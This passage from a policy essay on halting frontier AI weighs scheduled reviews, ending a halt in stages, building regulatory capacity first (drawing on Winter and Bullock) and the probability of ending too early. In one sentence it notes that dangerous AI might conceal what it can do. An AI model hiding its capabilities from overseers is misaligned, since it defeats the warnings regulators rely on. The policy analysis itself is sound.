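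A scheduled review takes few resources and forces officials to look at new evidence. But officials can easily ignore a review if nothing happens when they miss it, and even a presidential deadline did not make the FAA finish on time. If a missed review ended the halt automatically, officials would have a strong reason to hold it, but opponents of the halt could end it by obstructing the review. Reviewers also need something to replace a ban with, as American officials had when they ended the 2014 gain-of-function pause.

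Governments could also support other technologies during a halt, with research money and faster approvals. The recent nuclear reforms show that a government can speed up one technology while it worries about another. Such support would offset some of the harm if caution did spread. It could also make the halt last longer. Bostrom calculates that people would lose less by waiting for superintelligence if medicine were better, so the more successful other technologies were, the less urgently people would want the halt to end.

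### Building capacity before restricting

Winter and Bullock (2026) propose in *Radical Optionality* that governments avoid strict rules for now while they learn how to regulate AI well. They want governments to hire experts, set up secure testing, get information from developers, and create legal powers that officials could use if a serious danger appeared. They think these preparations would cost AI companies almost nothing but take years, so governments should start before they know whether they will need them.

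Part of their case is that governments predict technology badly and that a commitment to one regulatory approach is difficult and costly to change. One of their examples is a 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They also expect an unprepared government to regulate harshly and incompetently once it is alarmed. They think a measure can be worth paying for even if the money has a 95 per cent chance of being wasted, because a 5 per cent chance of making the arrival of such powerful AI go better is worth so much.

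The plan would avoid most of the dangers of a long halt, but it has its own risks. An agency with many staff and flexible powers could start restricting AI sooner than its founders intended, as Higgs's account of government would predict. The plan also assumes that officials will be warned in time to act. People who expect dangerous AI to arrive suddenly, or to conceal what it can do, have little reason to accept that assumption.

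Winter and Bullock add that neither a treaty against frontier AI nor a moratorium on building data centres has a realistic chance of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe. This still looks right for national laws, though some American towns have already adopted moratoria on data centres. Supporters of a halt could still accept much of the proposal, because a government that cannot test AI systems itself will not know when to end a halt and will have to rely on either the companies that want to resume or the agency that enforces the ban.

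### The risk of ending too soon

Every feature that makes a halt easier to end also makes it easier to end by mistake. Suppose that AI remains dangerous for ten years and that each review has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. With a review every year, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. With a review every five years, it is about 10 per cent. But once AI is safe, the halt would continue until the next review, which would be an average of six months away with annual reviews and two and a half years away with reviews every five years.

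How easy a halt should be to end depends on whether it would be worse to end it too early or too late. Ending it late would delay the benefits of AI, and by Bostrom's estimate many people would die in the meantime. People who think an early end could kill everyone would accept a long delay to avoid that, while people who expect AI accidents to be serious but recoverable would want frequent reviews and an early sunset date.

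The nuclear moratorium of 1958 shows the danger of making exit too easy. It relied on informal promises, and the Soviet Union could prepare its tests in secret and announce them only days in advance. The 1963 treaty's notice period would at least give other countries time to respond. A similar period in an AI agreement would give governments time to argue with a member that wanted to leave, though that member could also use the time to prepare for training.

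Governments could also end a halt in stages, as NIH did with its guidelines. They could allow somewhat larger models first and wait for the results before allowing more. After a bad result, NIH could have tightened its rules again, and laboratories could have destroyed the bacteria. Governments could also stop further training, but they might be unable to remove a dangerous model if someone had already copied it.
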